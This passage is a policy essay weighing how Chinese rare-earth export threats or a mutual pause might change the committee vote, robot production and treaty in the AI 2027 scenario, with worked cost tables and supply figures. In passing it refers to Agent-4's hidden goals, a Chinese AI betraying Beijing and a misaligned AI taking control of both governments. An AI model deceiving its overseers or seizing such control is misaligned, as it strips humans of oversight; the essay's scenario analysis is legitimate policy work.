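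The simulation has other limits. The models had learned about the aftermath of the 2022 controls during training. The files came from public records, which cover lobbying and official statements better than private negotiation. The agents' characters drew partly on AI 2027 and AI 2040, so the simulation is not an independent check on either. In another test, on many policies, separate agents were worse at predicting whom a policy would help or harm than a single model that considered all the parties together. The single model scored 0.77 out of 1, while the agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of discussion.

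Still, the instruction made a large difference. The agents could have dealt with a rival all along, but didn't until someone assigned it to them. A scenario writer makes a similar choice when deciding what Beijing may do.

### The October vote with a mineral threat

In the race ending, six committee members vote to continue. If Beijing threatened in October 2027, before that vote, to stop exporting rare-earth magnets unless OpenBrain shut down Agent-4, two of the six would have to switch for the committee to slow down.

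Suppose a member thinks a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points and puts the harm of a catastrophe at 1,000 units. The pause is then worth 100 units. The member puts the harm of losing ground to China at 120 units, and so votes to continue. The threat of a cutoff adds its expected harm to the case for pausing. In the earlier invented example, that harm was 0.5 × 10 × 12, or 60 units.

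| What Beijing does | Value of pausing | Cost of pausing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 | Continue |
| Threatens a cutoff that would last 12 months | 160 | 120 | Pause |
| Makes the same threat, but AI would end the shortage in 3 months | 115 | 120 | Continue |
| Pauses its own AI under inspection, with no threat | 100 | 60 | Pause |
| Threatens a 12-month cutoff after gaining more American chips | 160 | 180 | Continue |

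A Chinese pause would influence the committee more than a threat, because it directly addresses the committee's fear of falling behind. In AI 2027, Beijing already wants a mutual slowdown, so the simplest change to the story is for China's leader to make his November offer in October. A guaranteed supply of magnets could make the offer more attractive, and a right to cut off that supply if America ended its pause would help enforce the deal.

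The calculation leaves out the interests of the members making the decision. They would lose a lot of power if they slowed down, as the AI Futures Project notes, and cheap magnets would not make up for that.

If Beijing relied on the threat alone, it would also need to win a more valuable concession than it did in 2025. Its controls that year won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which few voters had heard of. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is the most valuable technology in the world, and the officials on the committee regard it as a military advantage. Trump's advisers would not release even Blackwell chips during the real dispute.

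A threat to cut off rare earths could also make the race more reckless. AI 2027 mentions minerals only once, when superintelligent machines open mines on the seabed and invent better ways to process ore. A president who believed this would see superintelligence as the way to end dependence on China, and would have a reason to hurry before stocks ran down. Beijing would expect to lose its leverage and might use it early. Rendall and colleagues describe fear of a shifting balance of power as an old cause of war, and in AI 2027 the Pentagon is already planning strikes on Chinese data centres.

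If Beijing uses its leverage to get chips, a slowdown becomes harder to win later, even if Beijing wants one. In AI 2027, China's computing power in mid-2026 equals 3 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 12 percent of the world's total. If China had used its minerals to obtain a million H200s, which are about as fast, it would have had the equivalent of 4 million, or about 16 percent. DeepCent would then have been closer behind in October 2027, and the committee would have been more afraid to pause. The last row of the table describes this case.

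If Beijing's threat persuades the committee to pause but China keeps racing, the story follows AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which humanity survives but the Communist Party falls. In that ending, DeepCent keeps a misaligned model because China's leaders fear falling further behind if they stop to fix it. A mutual pause would give Chinese researchers time to fix the model, which is another reason for Beijing to offer one instead of only making demands.

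Minerals would matter more once both countries started building robots. In the slowdown ending, robot production is heading for a million a month by mid-2028. If each robot needed as much magnet material as one electric car motor, 1 to 2 kilograms, that output would need 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes a month. China sent the United States about 620 tonnes of magnets a month in 2024, and MP Materials plans to make about 830 tonnes a month in America after it expands. Beijing could therefore slow the American build-up and ask for better terms in the 2028 treaty.

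| Event in AI 2027 | What mineral leverage could change |
|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | Nothing, since Beijing would still want the model |
| The October vote | Possibly the result, especially if China also pauses |
| Agent-4's hidden goals | Nothing |
| American robot production in 2028 | It could be slower until other magnet suppliers expand |
| The treaty of 2028 | China could get better terms on paper |
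| The Chinese AI's betrayal of Beijing | Nothing, unless an earlier pause lets researchers fix the AI |

Once a misaligned AI controls both governments' decisions, China's rare-earth magnets no longer give it leverage over the US. In the race ending of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues think people probably lose their last chance of keeping control in December 2027, so Chinese leverage would have to work before then.

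### What the scenario writers could answer

The best defence of how "AI 2027" treats rare earths is that a cutoff would not leave any data centre in the story short of chips in time to affect the outcome. Agent-5 is running a month after the October vote, whereas TSMC said in 2025 that it had enough rare earths for one to two years.

That is right about chips but less convincing about politics. Ford closed a plant within two months of China's first controls in 2025. That October, Beijing won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in three weeks, before most of China's new rules had taken effect. A president can respond to the prospect of idle car factories long before an AI company notices a shortage. AI may also develop more slowly than in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long, which would leave time for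 shortages of chipmaking machines to matter too.

Another defence of AI 2027 is that every story leaves things out. It was published on 3 April 2025, the day before China began licensing exports of the seven rare earths, so it could hardly have drawn on that year's events. China's earlier ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States had done little visible harm. AI 2027 doesn't insist on its particular version of events and invites readers to write their own branches. A longer list of trade measures might only have distracted readers from the central danger that a company could build an AI it doesn't control.

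This simplification makes Beijing's choices look starker than they need to. In these scenarios, when China falls behind, its leaders can steal, attack Taiwan or plead for a treaty. A reader could easily conclude that Washington must either win or trust its rival. Export licences give both governments an intermediate option, because each can tighten or relax them gradually and see how the other responds.

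The writers' third answer is that AI 2027 already includes bargaining. In the scenario, China offers unprecedented concessions, which could include all the magnets America wants, and the president still says no. On this view, leverage fails against a government that expects total victory. The scenario doesn't fully test this, because Beijing offers concessions without threatening to withhold anything. "Why stop when we are winning?" would be harder to say if carmakers were closing and an election was a year away. But a president who expected superintelligence within weeks might accept even the closures and the electoral risk.

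*AI 2040* centers on a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes the political change it would need. He notes that the plan's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that in their own analysis the deal has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years.

Chinese leverage could supply some of the missing pressure by making a refusal to negotiate more damaging for Washington. It would do less to sustain the agreement in AI 2040, which depends on both countries keeping their promises for about a decade. Beijing's threat will weaken after 2028 if new magnet plants open on schedule.
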